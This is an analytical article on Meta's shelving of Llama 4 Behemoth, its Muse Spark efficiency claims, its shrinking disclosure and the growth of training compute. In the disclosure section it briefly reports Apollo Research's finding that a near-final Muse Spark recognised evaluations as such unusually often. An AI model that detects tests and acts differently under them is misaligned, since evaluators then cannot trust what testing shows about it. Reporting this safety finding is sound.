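Meta seems to have shelved Behemoth in August. On 19 August, the *Times* reported that Wang's team had abandoned the model and was developing a new one from scratch, according to Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025). The same day, Wang told staff that he was splitting the lab into four teams (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Restructures AI Group Again in Pursuit of Superintelligence*, 2025). Ten days later, the *Financial Times* reported that Meta was no longer actively working on releasing Behemoth to the public after it "failed to perform as hoped" (Murphy, Criddle and Hammond, *Zuckerberg's AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*, 2025).

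The *Financial Times* wording is narrower than the *Times* wording, because a company can give up on releasing a model and still use it internally, for instance to teach smaller ones. "From scratch" also turned out to be only partly right. Meta built Muse Spark, the new lab's first major model, partly with code and datasets from Llama 4, according to Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI*.

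The delay and the shelving may have had different causes. Weak performance would explain why Meta didn't release Behemoth in the spring. By July, new leaders were deciding its future. They had not built it, had been hired to work on something newer, and were debating whether Meta's best models should be open. Rivals were releasing new models while Behemoth was not being tested. After that change of leadership, Meta might have shelved even a fairly good model.

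### Meta's public replies

Meta has said little about any of this. It declined to comment to the Journal in May.

In July, a spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that Meta's position on open-source AI was "unchanged" and that it would keep training both open and closed models. "We haven't released everything we've developed historically," the spokesperson added, according to BusinessGhana, which carried the article. The statement was consistent with keeping Behemoth private, but the spokesperson did not comment on that model.

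Meta answered several other points in the *Financial Times* article, dismissing a claim that Wang and Zuckerberg disagreed over timelines as "manufactured tension without basis in fact". The article includes no denial from Meta of its reporting on Behemoth. This is slight evidence that the reporting was accurate, but Meta may have chosen not to discuss an unreleased model.

Meta has not confirmed the missed targets, the end of training, the poor test results or the decision to drop the release. Three newspapers reported that Behemoth had performed badly, which makes the basic claim credible, but they may have relied on some of the same sources. Some sources may also have had reasons to be harsh, since executives who had set the targets could blame the team and the new lab's members had an interest in a fresh start.

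### Falling returns to scale

Critics of scaling took Llama 4 as a sign that training larger models on more data was no longer paying off. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, wrote in his April 2025 blog post *Deep Learning, Deep Scandal* that it was one of the clearest signs that the technology had reached "a point of diminishing results". He argued that nobody can predict a model's performance entirely from its size and the size of its dataset, and noted that OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic had also failed to build what he would call a GPT-5-level model.

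Others drew similar conclusions from Behemoth's delay. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv of New York University told the Journal that progress was "quite small across all the labs, all the models". The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had expected GPT-5 around mid-2024 but released a model it called GPT-4.5 instead, and that Anthropic had not released its promised Claude 3.5 Opus. *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025) reported that some experts expected further gains to become slower and prohibitively expensive.

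Testing this claim requires a definition of "diminishing returns." Scaling laws already predict that gains shrink as compute grows. Gwern argues in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that the phrase should instead mean that models are doing worse than the known scaling laws predict.

Behemoth is a poor test of that stronger claim. Meta hasn't published its loss, so nobody outside the company can compare it with a forecast. Even a published loss would be weak evidence, because the estimated compute was only about 1.4 times that of the 405B model, and the expected improvement in loss is probably smaller than the random variation that Choshen and colleagues found between otherwise identical runs. Meta also changed the model's design, data, number format and post-training, and any of those changes could explain a disappointing result.

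Marcus's evidence was even weaker, because he was writing about the reception of the models Meta had just released, which took less compute to train than Llama 3.1 70B.

The comparison with other companies also looks less convincing now. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 a week after the Journal's article, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and models have improved quickly since. But both companies were by then relying heavily on reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show whether pre-training alone was bringing smaller gains than expected.

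### Mistakes in the run

The most detailed explanation comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI chips and data centres. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) lists four main causes of what it calls a failed run: the attention design, the method of assigning tokens to experts, the quality of the data and the way Meta scaled up its experiments. It presents these as beliefs and names no sources for the technical details.

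#### Attention

Patel and colleagues believe that Meta used chunked attention to limit the compute that long texts require. This method divides the text into fixed blocks, and most layers compare each token only with earlier tokens in its own block. With blocks of 8,000 tokens, a 128,000-token document would need about a sixteenth as many comparisons in those layers.

In those layers, though, the first token in each block can't use any of the text before it. Other layers still cover the whole text, but Patel and colleagues think there were too few to make up for this. They argue that this hurt reasoning in particular, because a model working through a hard problem can write more text than fits in one block. They also believe Meta lacked the long-text tests that would have revealed the problem in time.

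Meta has not described Behemoth's attention in enough detail to check this. The released models, Scout and Maverick, did poorly on Fiction.live's questions about long stories, which fits the account. But Patel and colleagues say that Scout and Maverick avoided some of Behemoth's flawed design choices, without saying which, so the two models' low scores don't show what was wrong with Behemoth.

#### Expert routing

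A mixture-of-experts model uses a router to decide which experts handle each token. The router usually sends each token to the expert or experts that score highest for it, a rule called token choice. Some experts can then receive too many tokens while others get too little training.

Expert choice reverses the rule, and each expert takes a fixed number of its highest-scoring tokens. If a batch has T tokens, the model has E experts and each token would normally go to K of them, then each expert takes

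N = K × T / E

tokens. With 16,000 tokens, 16 experts and one expert per token, every expert gets exactly 1,000. This keeps the chips evenly busy, but several experts may pick the same token while no expert picks another.

Expert choice also causes problems when people use the model. During training, each expert can choose tokens from a whole batch of text at once. When the model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time for each user, so each expert has very few tokens to choose from and can't look ahead at text the model hasn't written yet. Developers therefore usually finish training with token choice.

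According to Patel and colleagues, Meta switched to token choice partway through Behemoth's training run, and the resulting model was meaningfully worse than one trained with token choice throughout. Meta's announcement describes token choice for Maverick but doesn't say whether Behemoth used it. Outsiders could check the claim if Meta published the run's loss curve, since a damaging switch should appear as a jump in loss followed by an incomplete recovery.

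#### Data

Patel and colleagues also say that Meta switched during the run from public collections such as Common Crawl to data from its own web crawler. The new data should have been better, but the team struggled to clean it and remove duplicates because they hadn't tested the process at that scale. They add that Meta, unlike its main rivals, didn't use YouTube, a rich source of lecture transcripts.

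A data problem could do this much damage. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta credited its progress over earlier Llamas mainly to better and more varied data and to larger scale. But Meta had already built a thorough system for removing duplicates, so this explanation holds only if that system failed on a new kind of input. Meta also reused some Llama 4 datasets for Muse Spark, which suggests that the new lab didn't consider all of the data bad.

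The SemiAnalysis figure for Behemoth's training data conflicts with Meta's. Patel and colleagues wrote that the data was "3-4x order of magnitude larger" than the 405B model's 15 trillion tokens, which must mean three to four times as much, or 45 to 60 trillion. Meta reported more than 30 trillion. At 45 trillion tokens, Behemoth's compute would be 7.8×10^25 FLOP, close to the upper estimate from the failure record of Meta's 32,000-GPU job. The lower end of the SemiAnalysis range is possible, but nothing else supports 60 trillion.

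#### Organisation

The last charge is that Meta had competing research directions and nobody with the authority to choose between them. Patel and colleagues say that some design choices went into the model without proper ablations, which are experiments that change one component at a time to measure its effect. In April, Meta had given a nearly opposite account of one part of the process, reporting that the training settings it chose with its MetaP method carried over well between models of different sizes. Both accounts can be true, because a model can have well-chosen training settings and still be poorly designed.

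Other reports also describe trouble inside the organisation. *Llama 4* (2025), an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, described signs of "cultural challenges" throughout the history of Meta's generative AI group. The Journal reported that 11 of the 14 researchers on the first Llama paper had left.

These facts explain less than they seem to. Every Llama after the first, including the successful 405B model, was built by a different team from the original one. The generative AI group's problems, if they dated from its beginnings, did not stop Llama 3 from succeeding either. Murphy and colleagues counted four reorganisations of Meta's AI work in six months, but Behemoth was already well into training when that period began, so the upheaval of summer 2025 cannot have harmed its pre-training.

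### A small increase in compute

A simpler explanation, from outside analysts who think Meta cancelled a larger run, is that Behemoth was never going to be much better than the 405B model because it took only slightly more compute to train.

Llama 3.1 gives a rough idea of how little Behemoth's extra compute would have raised its scores. The 405B model took six times as much compute as the 70B model, an increase of 0.78 orders of magnitude. The increase from the 405B model's 3.8×10^25 FLOP to Behemoth's 5.2×10^25 is only 0.14 orders of magnitude, or about 17% as large. If scores rose at the same rate as between the 70B and 405B models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Behemoth would have gained about 17% as many points over the 405B model as that model gained over the 70B.

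The table gives this estimate and two more generous ones. The twofold column uses the upper compute estimate from the failure record, 7.6×10^25 FLOP. The fourfold column uses a rough outside estimate that the mixture-of-experts design made each FLOP about three times as effective.

| Benchmark | Measured gain, 70B to 405B (6× compute) | Expected gain at 1.4× | Expected gain at 2× | Expected gain at 4× |
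|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.7 points | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 6.9 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| GPQA | 4.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| MATH | 5.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| HumanEval | 8.5 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 6.7 |

At 1.4 times the compute, the gains would be very hard to detect. On HumanEval, a gain of 1.5 points is two or three tasks. On a 198-question test such as GPQA Diamond, the score of a model that gets half the questions right has a standard error of about 3.6 points, several times the expected gain.

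The estimates of the expected gains are rough because they are biased in both directions. The 70B model had learned from the 405B model's outputs, which narrowed the gap between the two and biases the estimates downward. It was also further than the 405B model from the best balance of model size and training data, which biases them upward.

Still, the comparison shows that this explanation is incomplete. Behemoth differed from Llama 3.1 405B in design, data and post-training as well as scale, and the same changes produced large gains in Maverick, which took only 6% as much compute as the 405B model. Meta reported that the final version of Maverick beat that of the 405B model by 7 points on MMLU-Pro (80.5% to 73.4%), 21 on GPQA Diamond, and 16 on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems (43.4% to 27.7%). Behemoth was also Maverick's teacher, so it should have shown gains of at least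 that order unless something had gone wrong.

If staff were instead comparing Behemoth with Maverick, Behemoth used about 23 times as much compute, not 1.4 times. The same calculation would give Behemoth a lead of about 8 points on GPQA and 12 on MMLU-Pro. Saturation and distillation would both reduce that lead, perhaps by a lot.

Meta also knew the size of the run in advance and could have used scaling laws to forecast Behemoth's results, as it had for the 405B model. A run that performed as forecast might disappoint investors or customers, but it shouldn't have surprised the engineers. The people who spoke to the Journal, however, described engineers struggling to improve the model and worried that it wouldn't live up to Meta's public claims.

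### The move to reasoning models

Meta may also have been building the wrong kind of model. In late 2024 and early 2025, its rivals moved to reasoning models, which go through a great deal of reinforcement learning in training and write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms* concluded that Meta "appears to have missed this shift". In July, Fortune noted that Meta had still not released a reasoning model, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba had.

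The available scores support this explanation of Meta's market position. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model released days before Llama 4, scored far above Maverick on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Meta claimed only that Behemoth led non-reasoning models in certain areas, and Interconnects judged within days that Gemini 2.5 Pro outclassed it. Interconnects also objected to a separate category for non-reasoning models, because reasoning models often do better even on tests not designed for them. By that standard, Behemoth could have met all of Meta's claims and still been behind at release.

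Zuckerberg's hiring also suggests this. His memo lists 11 new researchers and their past work. Going by its descriptions, eight of them had helped build reasoning models at OpenAI or Google, and the first on the list had "pioneered RL on chain of thought". One had also led Google's pre-training for Gemini, so Meta was not looking only for reasoning expertise.

Meta reported using reinforcement learning on a large scale for Behemoth, but it may not have done enough, and Behemoth's size meant that doing more would take a lot of compute. Generating a token and then training on it takes about 8 FLOP per active parameter. With 10^24 FLOP, about 2% of Behemoth's pre-training compute, Meta could generate and train on roughly 430 billion tokens for Behemoth but 7.4 trillion for Maverick.

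This account does not easily explain why Meta shelved Behemoth. Further training can turn a strong pre-trained model into a reasoning model, and by July Meta had reportedly finished training Behemoth and had just hired people who knew how to do this. The new team chose to build other models. It may have judged Behemoth a weak starting point, or too expensive to train further and run, or it may have preferred its own design.

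### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The four explanations are compatible. Meta could have made mistakes in a run that was only slightly larger than the last one and that would have trailed reasoning models even if it had gone well. But the explanations predict different results in tests that Meta could have run, and some of the records needed for those tests probably exist.

| Explanation | Loss compared with Meta's forecast | Scores before post-training, compared with the 405B model | What would improve the model |
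|---|---|---|---|
| Falling returns to scale | Worse, even with a sound design | Smaller gain than the compute and design predict | Little, short of a new method |
| Mistakes in the run | Worse, perhaps with setbacks when routing or data changed | Smaller gain than the compute and design predict | A corrected run of the same size |
| Small increase in compute | On target | Small gain | A much larger run |
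| Move to reasoning models | On target | Gain in line with the forecast | More reinforcement learning |

The pre-training loss is the most useful measurement because it would show whether pre-training went as planned, before post-training could hide or fix any problems. A loss on target would largely rule out both diminishing returns and serious mistakes in pre-training.

If Behemoth's loss was worse than forecast, Meta would need to train smaller models of the same design, at several sizes, to find the cause. These would show whether the design was already weak at small scale, which would point to a mistake, or whether the results fell short of the forecast only at the largest scale. Data problems that began partway through the run would not appear in the smaller models unless Meta trained them on the same sequence of data.

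For Llama 3.1, Meta published its scaling-law method, its forecast and a chart of the small models' results, but it has published none of these for Behemoth. The closest available substitute is a comparison with a later model. If a newer recipe reached the same quality with much less compute, that would suggest that Llama 4's recipe was at fault. Meta has claimed this kind of compute saving for Muse Spark, but its baseline is Maverick, not Behemoth.

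## Muse Spark: Meta's efficiency claim and the end of full disclosure

Meta released Muse Spark, the first large model from its new superintelligence lab, on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4. It is a reasoning model that works with images as well as text, and Meta kept its weights private. The lab had spent nine months rebuilding its pre-training method, changing the architecture, optimisation and data selection. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that the new method can match the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute".

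### How Meta measured the saving

Meta trained a series of small models with the new recipe and fitted a scaling law to their results. Meta could then estimate how many FLOP the recipe needs to reach a given level of performance and compare that with Maverick.

Maverick's pre-training took about 2.2×10^24 FLOP. Meta is therefore claiming that a model trained with the new recipe on less than a tenth of that compute, or under about 2×10^23 FLOP, would match Maverick. That would be remarkable, since Llama 3.1 8B took more than three times that much compute.

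The extrapolation was probably short. Meta's small test models for Llama 3.1 used up to 10^22 FLOP. If the Muse team's test models were similar in size, the target was only about 20 times larger than the largest test model, compared with 3,800 times for the 405B model.

The announcement doesn't specify how performance is measured, which affects the size of the saving. The measure could be loss or a set of benchmark scores. The announcement also doesn't show whether the saving is the same at every level of performance. The saving grows with scale if the new recipe's scaling curve is steeper than the old one's, and shrinks if it is flatter. A tenfold gain at Maverick's level could therefore be much more or much less than tenfold for a model of Behemoth's size.

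### What Meta did not claim

Many reports misread this as a statement about Muse Spark's own training run. In *Meta's Muse Spark Does More With Less*, Bowling (2026) wrote, "Meta just trained a smarter model on a tenth of the compute." The newsletter article *Life After Llama* also applied the saving to Muse Spark. The tenth refers to a hypothetical model only as good as Maverick. Meta's announcement gives no compute figure for Muse Spark, which is much better than Maverick and may have taken more compute to train.

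A later release makes the popular version of the claim, that Muse Spark was trained with a tenth of Maverick's compute, very unlikely. In October 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active. Pre-training such a model takes about 2.5×10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens. If the original Muse Spark was the same size, a tenth of Maverick's compute would have covered only about 0.9 trillion tokens. That is roughly a seventeenth of what Llama 3.1 405B was trained on, and about one token per parameter.

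Bowling also expected the saving to make AI tools cheaper for small businesses. But Muse Spark Open uses about 2.5 times as many active parameters per token as Maverick, so it takes more compute to run.

### What the claim implies for Llama 4

If Meta's figure is right, its new recipe was equivalent to increasing compute more than tenfold, whereas Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 run, is usually estimated to have used only 1.4 times as much compute as the 405B model. This fits the view that Meta's methods held Llama 4 back more than the limits of scale did, though several things complicate the comparison.

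Meta trained Maverick far past the compute-optimal point, using about 1,300 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 100 for Behemoth. A compute-optimal model could therefore have matched Maverick with less compute, even with the old recipe.

The loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 gives a rough estimate of how much compute a larger model trained on fewer tokens would save. With their constants, a dense model with 17 billion parameters trained on 22 trillion tokens has the same predicted loss as one with 48 billion parameters trained on 4.8 trillion tokens. The second model takes about 1.4×10^24 FLOP, and the first takes 1.6 times as much. The factor for Maverick is probably smaller, because mixture-of-experts models need more tokens per active parameter. Over-training therefore explains only a small part of a tenfold gap.

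Maverick's over-training might explain none of the claimed efficiency gain. systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)* describes the baseline as the recipe used for Maverick. If Meta fitted a second scaling law to small models trained with that recipe, both sides of the comparison could have been compute-optimal. If it used Maverick's actual compute and scores, the over-training makes Muse Spark's gain look larger.

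The two recipes are also a year apart, and the whole field improved in that time. If the field had learned over that year to reach a given quality with a third of the compute, this and over-training would together account for a factor of about five, leaving a factor of two or more for problems specific to Llama 4. Meta also described Muse Spark as significantly more efficient than the leading base models it could compare. That would mean the new lab did more than catch up, but Meta neither names those models nor gives a figure in the text of the announcement.

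Distillation biases the comparison the other way. Maverick's 2.2×10^24 FLOP leaves out the compute used to train its teacher, Behemoth. Unless the small Muse models also learned from a stronger teacher, the new recipe had to match Maverick without that advantage.

Nobody outside Meta has reproduced the measurement. Testing the released weights of Muse Spark Open would not be enough, because they also reflect post-training. An outsider would need the small models' results and the performance level Meta chose.

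### Independent scores

Maverick scored 50 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index in April 2025, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Muse Spark 52 a year later. The two scores can't be compared, because the firm changes the tests in its index. Artificial Analysis (2026) also gave the original version of Muse Spark 43 in August, and its *Muse Spark Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists an estimated 31.

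Rank at release is a better guide. Muse Spark was among the top five models that Artificial Analysis had tested, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Maverick had ranked 15th of 101 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The indexes differ, but the gap in rank is large enough to show that Meta had recovered most of the ground it lost with Llama 4.

Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* that Muse Spark was arguably a step back for Meta, because Llama 3.1 405B had led open models at its release, while Muse Spark trailed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two open Chinese models released around the same time, on most benchmarks. They thought Meta's rate of improvement mattered more than its position in April.

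None of these scores measures the efficiency of pre-training, because Muse Spark also went through large-scale reinforcement learning. Meta charted how this training changed the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt and the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts. Each share rose by a roughly constant amount with every doubling of training steps. The second measure matters because a model can become more reliable by settling on one approach and losing the variety that lets it solve harder problems. Meta reported this compute in steps, which outsiders cannot convert into FLOP.

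Muse Spark's scores also depend on how much compute it uses to answer. Meta reported a score of 58% on Humanity's Last Exam in Contemplating mode, which runs several copies of the model in parallel on the same problem. Llama 3.3 70B had scored 4%. Artificial Analysis measured 45% for a newer version, Muse Spark 1.1. Some of the gap between 58% and 45% probably comes from the extra computation, though the two tests may have differed in other ways.

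### The scaling ladder

Meta called Muse Spark the first step on a "scaling ladder". According to Fortune, each generation must validate the last before the company trains anything larger. This addresses a weakness in the efficiency claim, since a recipe that saves compute in small models may lose that advantage in large ones. It also differs from Meta's approach to Llama 4, if SemiAnalysis was right that Meta used some design choices in Behemoth without testing them properly.

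Meta released three updates to Muse Spark over the next five months. *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* is dated 9 July, version 1.2 followed in early August, and *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) came out on 2 September. In August, Artificial Analysis scored version 1.2 at 54, up from 51 for version 1.1 and 43 for the original. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed version 1.3 at 59 or above, but the firm's tests seem to have changed again in between, since its score for version 1.2 on a banking-support test rose from 27% in August to 35% in September.

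If all these versions share one pre-trained model, as their numbering suggests, then post-training produced the entire 11-point gain from April's version to August's, and the pre-training FLOP count is the same for both.

Meta released the next models in the series, Muse Wonder, on 12 October. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes their base models as "larger" and "stronger" than earlier ones. Meta tested the effect of the added scale by comparing the top version, Muse Wonder Full, with Muse Spark 1.3 at several levels of reasoning effort. One set of tasks resembled those Meta had focused on in post-training, and the other covered tasks it had not targeted. At a given score on the familiar tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar ones than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 predicted. Meta concluded that what a model learns in post-training carries over to new tasks more effectively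 when the base model is stronger.

This is the closest Meta has come since Llama 3.1 to showing a benefit from larger pre-training runs, and it suggests that ordinary benchmarks may understate that benefit. But Meta chose both sets of tasks, and the base models may differ in data and design as well as size. Without the compute figure for each model, readers can't calculate the improvement per FLOP.

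The failure record gives some information about the run, but not its size. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, its new cluster in Ohio. Useful work took up more than 85% of the time in pre-training and more than 90% in reinforcement learning. The jobs ran for about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions, close to the 50,000 that Epoch AI calculated for the 405B run. Meta's later 32,000-GPU job ran for about 83,000. One possible reason for the lower figure at Prometheus is its newer hardware, in which 72 GPUs work as a single unit.

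At 47,000 GPU-hours per interruption, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop every 28 minutes, and a job on 30,000 every 94 minutes. To keep 85% of the time productive, Meta could lose an average of only about 4 minutes per stop in the larger job, or 14 in the smaller. Meta has reported recovery times of 3 to 10 minutes for very large jobs, which is consistent with either size. The size of Prometheus, which has hundreds of thousands of GPUs, is also a poor guide to the size of a single job, because its buildings are spread over six campuses and Kan and colleagues expect Meta to keep each pre-training run within one region of the network.

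### How disclosure shrank

The table shows what Meta released about five models. For the two Muse models, it covers Meta's announcements and the chip type, which comes from NVIDIA's *Scale Agentic Coding Workflows with Meta’s Muse Spark Open* (2026).

| | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | Llama 4 Behemoth (2025) | Muse Spark (April 2026) | Muse Spark Open (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
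| Total parameters | 405 billion | 400 billion | Nearly 2 trillion | Not given | 816 billion |
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 17 billion | 288 billion | Not given | 42 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | About 22 trillion | Unclear | Not given | Not given |
| Chips | Up to 16,384 H100s | H100s, number not given | 32,000 GPUs | Not given | GB300s, number not given |
| GPU-hours | 30.84 million | 2.38 million | Not given | Not given | Not given |
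| Total compute | 3.8×10^25 FLOP | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Weights | Released | Released | Not released | Not released | Released |

With Llama 3.1, Meta also published its scaling-law method, its data mix and a log of interruptions. Llama 4 came with a blog post and a model card, which still gave enough detail to estimate the released models' training compute. *Life After Llama* lists even Muse Spark's parameter count and architecture as undisclosed.

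Meta did publish a good deal about Muse Spark's behaviour. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks. The April announcement also included an awkward finding by the safety lab Apollo Research that a near-final version recognised evaluations as such more often than any other model the lab had observed.

Meta narrowed access to its models and then partly reopened it. At launch, Muse Spark was available only in Meta's own products and in a private preview for selected developers. Paid access for developers began with version 1.1, according to the newsletter article *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg promised in April that the Muse family would include new open models. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer,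 a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark, under a permissive licence, according to the model card that arpecious reproduces in *Optime 30B*.

Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, three days after Muse Wonder. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2, so Meta was releasing a model that it had already replaced twice. The licence has what Meta calls "limited commercial terms", which let many developers use the model for free.

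Estimating pre-training compute requires the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. The release of the weights made the parameter count available again, but the token count is still missing. If Meta trained Muse Spark Open on 22 trillion tokens, as it did Maverick, pre-training took about 5.5×10^24 FLOP. If it used 40 trillion, as it did for Scout, pre-training took about 1.0×10^25 FLOP, right at the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk, before counting any reinforcement learning.

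## How fast training compute grew at Meta and its rivals

Among the Meta runs whose training compute outsiders can calculate, compute rose by a very large factor from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 405B and then by a small one.

### Meta's largest known runs

In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues introduced the generation of Meta models before Llama 3. The largest had 70 billion parameters. *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024) gives the training data as 2 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives:

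6 × 70×10^9 × 2×10^12 = 8.4×10^23 FLOP

| Model | Date | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the previous run | Time since the previous run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8.4×10^23 | | |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | 45 | 12 months |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 (preview) | 5.2×10^25 (estimate) | 1.4 | 8.5 months |

Meta puts the first increase at "almost 50×". Its figure differs slightly from the one given here because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives Llama 2's token count as 1.8 trillion.

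Most of that increase was Meta catching up with OpenAI. GPT-4 came out four months before Llama 2 and took an estimated 25 times as much compute. A 25-fold increase would therefore have matched GPT-4, and only the remaining factor of 1.8 took Meta past it. Meta likewise rated the 405B model "on par" with GPT-4 and other leading models, and close to the best available.

Catching up was also easier than advancing the frontier because by 2024 Meta could buy much faster chips than OpenAI had used for GPT-4. Meta's 16,384 H100s had about twice the combined peak speed of the 25,000 A100s Epoch AI lists for GPT-4.

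Meta could not have kept up that pace for long. Another 45-fold increase would have required a run of about 1.7×10^27 FLOP by July 2025, more than three times the largest run on public record. Behemoth's increase was about 1.6 times a year. The higher estimate of 7.6×10^25 FLOP, based on the failure record of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, would make it 2.7 times a year.

### Growth since GPT-4

An annual growth rate comes from two runs and the time between them:

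growth per year = (later compute ÷ earlier compute)^(1 ÷ years between them)

xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 4.6×10^26 FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate. That is 22 times the 2.1×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which was released 1.93 years earlier. Raising 22 to the power of 1/1.93 gives about 5, so compute grew roughly fivefold each year. The table repeats the calculation for Meta's models, using the release dates in *Compute-intensive models* and, for Behemoth, the date Meta previewed it.

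| Latest model | Date | Multiple of GPT-4's compute | Years after GPT-4 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 1.8 | 1.36 | 1.55 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5 April 2025 | 2.5 | 2.06 | 1.55 |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 22 | 1.93 | 4.95 |

Grok 3 implies that training compute grew by a factor of 4.95 a year, while the Behemoth preview, released seven weeks later, implies a factor of 1.55. Over five years, the faster rate would multiply compute by about 3,000 and the slower one by about 9.

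The growth rate also depends on the starting point. Measured from Llama 2 instead of GPT-4, growth to Behemoth averages 11 times a year, because that period includes Meta's catching up. GPT-4's compute is also uncertain. Across Epoch AI's 90% interval for it, growth to Behemoth ranges from 1.1 to 2.5 times a year and growth to Grok 3 from 3.4 to 8.1. But an error in GPT-4's figure would move both rates in the same direction, and Grok 3 took about nine times as much compute as Behemoth regardless of that figure.

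More and faster chips account for most of the difference. Grok 3 trained on 100,000 H100s, four times as many chips as GPT-4, and each was about 3.2 times as fast, so the cluster was nearly 13 times as fast. Longer training or better utilisation would have to account for the remaining factor of 1.7. Behemoth's cluster of 32,000 GPUs was about four times as fast as GPT-4's and needed only about 48 days.

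Grok 3's figure is less certain than Meta's. Epoch AI estimated it from the length of the run on that cluster and from xAI's statements that Grok 2 took more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok 3 took about 15 times as much as Grok 2. If Grok 3 instead trained for three months at 40% utilisation, it took about 3.1×10^26 FLOP, and training compute grew 4-fold a year after GPT-4.

Fast growth in the record also doesn't show how much compute the typical leading model used. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP, only 3 of the 25 with a compute figure exceeded three times GPT-4's compute. By that measure, Meta's growth was ordinary, while xAI's was unusually fast.

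Epoch AI's article describes Behemoth as a model that used more than three times GPT-4's training compute without clearly beating its rivals, but Epoch AI estimates the figure at 2.5 times. Behemoth would exceed three times only if Meta trained it on more than about 36 trillion tokens, which is possible but not established.

### Epoch AI's trend and the largest runs in 2026

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. A separate Epoch AI summary gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold a year. The trend follows the top five models, and their compute has grown about 10,000-fold over the whole period.

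Two other figures from Epoch AI roughly account for the rate. Training costs grow 3.5 times a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance each year. Together, these would make training compute grow a little over 5 times a year.

Growth was about as fast before GPT-4. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, by the blogger tmychow, gives GPT-3's pre-training compute as 3×10^23 FLOP. GPT-4 used 70 times as much a little under three years later, a growth rate of about 4.6 times a year.

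The most recent part of the trend is hard to check. Epoch AI's 2026 summary still lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. If the record had kept growing fivefold each year, it would have reached about 4×10^27 FLOP by November 2026. Larger runs have probably taken place without disclosure, but growth may also have slowed, and one slow year would hardly show in a trend fitted to six years of data.

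Rough outside estimates for the largest models of 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, come to about 10^27 FLOP. One calculation assumes 300 megawatts of chips, equivalent to about 200,000 H100s, running for three months at 40% of their 8-bit peak speed. This gives 1.2×10^27 FLOP, more than twice Grok 4's total. Behemoth's chips reached 20% of their 8-bit peak, and at that rate the same cluster would deliver about 6×10^26 FLOP, slightly more than Grok 4's total. Both results are well below 4×10^27.

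Chip supply also limits how long the trend can last. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. If compute for the largest training run grows fivefold each year, its share of new chips doubles each year unless developers train for longer or use their chips more efficiently.

Forecasts that extend the trend therefore depend on investment as well as technology. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumed growth of 4.6 times a year, which would require a $200 billion training cluster by 2030. It forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, or roughly 10 if investment stalled and 80 if it boomed. Few developers now publish the figures needed to check which forecast was closest.

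### From pre-training to reinforcement learning

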